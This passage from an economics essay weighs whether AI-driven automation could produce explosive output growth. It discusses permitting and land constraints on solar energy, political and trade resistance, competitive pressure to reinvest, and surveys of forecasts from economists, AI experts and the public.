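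This is reasonable evidence that rules won't hold growth down for many decades, but much weaker evidence that they would let output double within weeks. England's bans lasted about sixty years. Even rules that eventually fail can cause years of delay, and so can ordinary permits, like those for the SunZia power line. An economy could not keep doubling every month if permits took even three months, unless businesses got them long before they needed them.

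Land would become a bigger problem with each doubling. Binder's solar film would deliver 40 watts per square metre, so doubling the world's present energy use would take about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. One country with a large desert could provide that. The fifth doubling would take 16 times as much, nearly the area of Australia, and many governments and landowners would have to agree to it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, growth could overcome such obstacles only through "massive property rights violations" and a change in institutions. That seems too strong for the first doubling but plausible for the fifth.

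Some local resistance has already begun. The chief economists in the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expect communities to push back against new data centres, which they think will raise utility bills and create few jobs. Wider political resistance is likely if machines replace most workers. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57% of the American public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists.

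Trade limits would matter less to a large country than to a small one. Binder's model has no foreign trade, so a country with a complete set of industries could in principle grow at the calculated rate without trading, but no country makes everything it needs for advanced chips. The 151 business economists in NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) were increasingly concerned about tariffs, geopolitical conflict and limits on immigration. Immigration limits would stop mattering for production once machines did all the work, but tariffs and conflict would still matter.

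### Would competition punish restraint?

Binder argues that people might save more than the Ramsey rule implies, because those who save less fall behind. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has grown fivefold and the second 2.2-fold, so the first produces more than twice as much.

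The calculation is correct, but it assumes that both countries already have the fastest-growing mix of industries. Starting from today's economy, reinvesting as much as possible instead of half brings forward the first doubling of energy output by only about two months. A cautious country would therefore have several years to notice its rival pulling ahead and respond. The example is also extreme because the faster country's people consume nothing. If that country reinvested 70%, its lead after two years would be only 38%.

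Competition would matter much more if growth were faster. If full reinvestment doubled output every month, a country that reinvested half would double its output every two months. After six months, its output would be an eighth that of a rival that started at the same size and reinvested everything.

This pressure was much weaker in the past because extra saving had diminishing returns. Under the formula that gives capital an exponent of 0.3, doubling the saving rate eventually makes a country only about 35% richer. We therefore can't learn much from history about how governments would act if restraint meant losing most of their relative power. They might race, but they might also agree on limits or cut off exports that a rival needed. Rivals have accepted some limits on nuclear weapons, though the weapons continued to spread.

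Companies are already increasing their investment in AI rapidly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that five American technology companies spent $155 billion on new capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and were on course for $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that such companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They infer from this spending that AI will add 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Even the highest figure is only about 12% a year when spread over four years.

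Investors can also stop funding the AI race. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) expect growth to continue, and most often put the start of the next recession in 2029 or later. They think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause.

### What do economists and forecasters expect?

The most detailed survey, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast average yearly growth in American real GDP, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress and then assuming rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do, and robots can work in any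 factory.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

(Median forecasts. Brackets give the median 10th and 90th percentiles.)

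Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for the late 2040s implies that output would take about 20 years to double. They most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. Some also mentioned shortages of energy and chips or the years it takes to build power plants and factories. Some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it.

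These reasons explain the forecasts for 2025–2029 better than those for 2045–2049. By then, companies would have had at least 15 years to adopt machines that could do most work, and to build the power stations they needed. The later forecasts make more sense if economists expect people to keep some essential tasks, or governments to slow adoption. The survey did not ask them to assume full automation, so their forecasts don't directly contradict Binder's growth rates.

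Other surveys point to moderate gains. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked panels of American and European economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the Americans agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European results were similar. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% of the 94 economists surveyed by the *Financial Times* in 2026 expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade.

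Forecasts for the near future are lower still. Economists at three large banks expect the American economy to grow 1.9–2.5% in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far.

Published forecasts vary far more than these surveys suggest. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra annual growth over the next decade. Even with 30 points added to ordinary growth, output would take about two and a half years to double.

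### Does a possible growth rate tell us what is likely?

Grilo objects that Binder's calculations are very little help in judging how likely an industrial explosion is. This objection applies to people's choices as well as to technology, because Binder doesn't estimate how likely full automation is or how likely people are to use it to grow output as fast as they can.

Moll and Imas list five conditions for double-digit GDP growth. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and the output must have buyers so that firms invest. AI must also automate research and avoid causing destructive cyberattacks. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years.

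The 17% is only an illustration, because the conditions are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Fewer of the conditions apply to physical output, since Binder's model includes no new research and no rise in household consumption. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year by 2100.

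Grilo is right about the overall probability, but Binder's results can still change it. People who dismissed explosive growth because they thought factories could not reproduce quickly enough have good reason to think it more likely. People who doubt that machines will do every task, or that governments will approve the building, have much less reason to change their minds.
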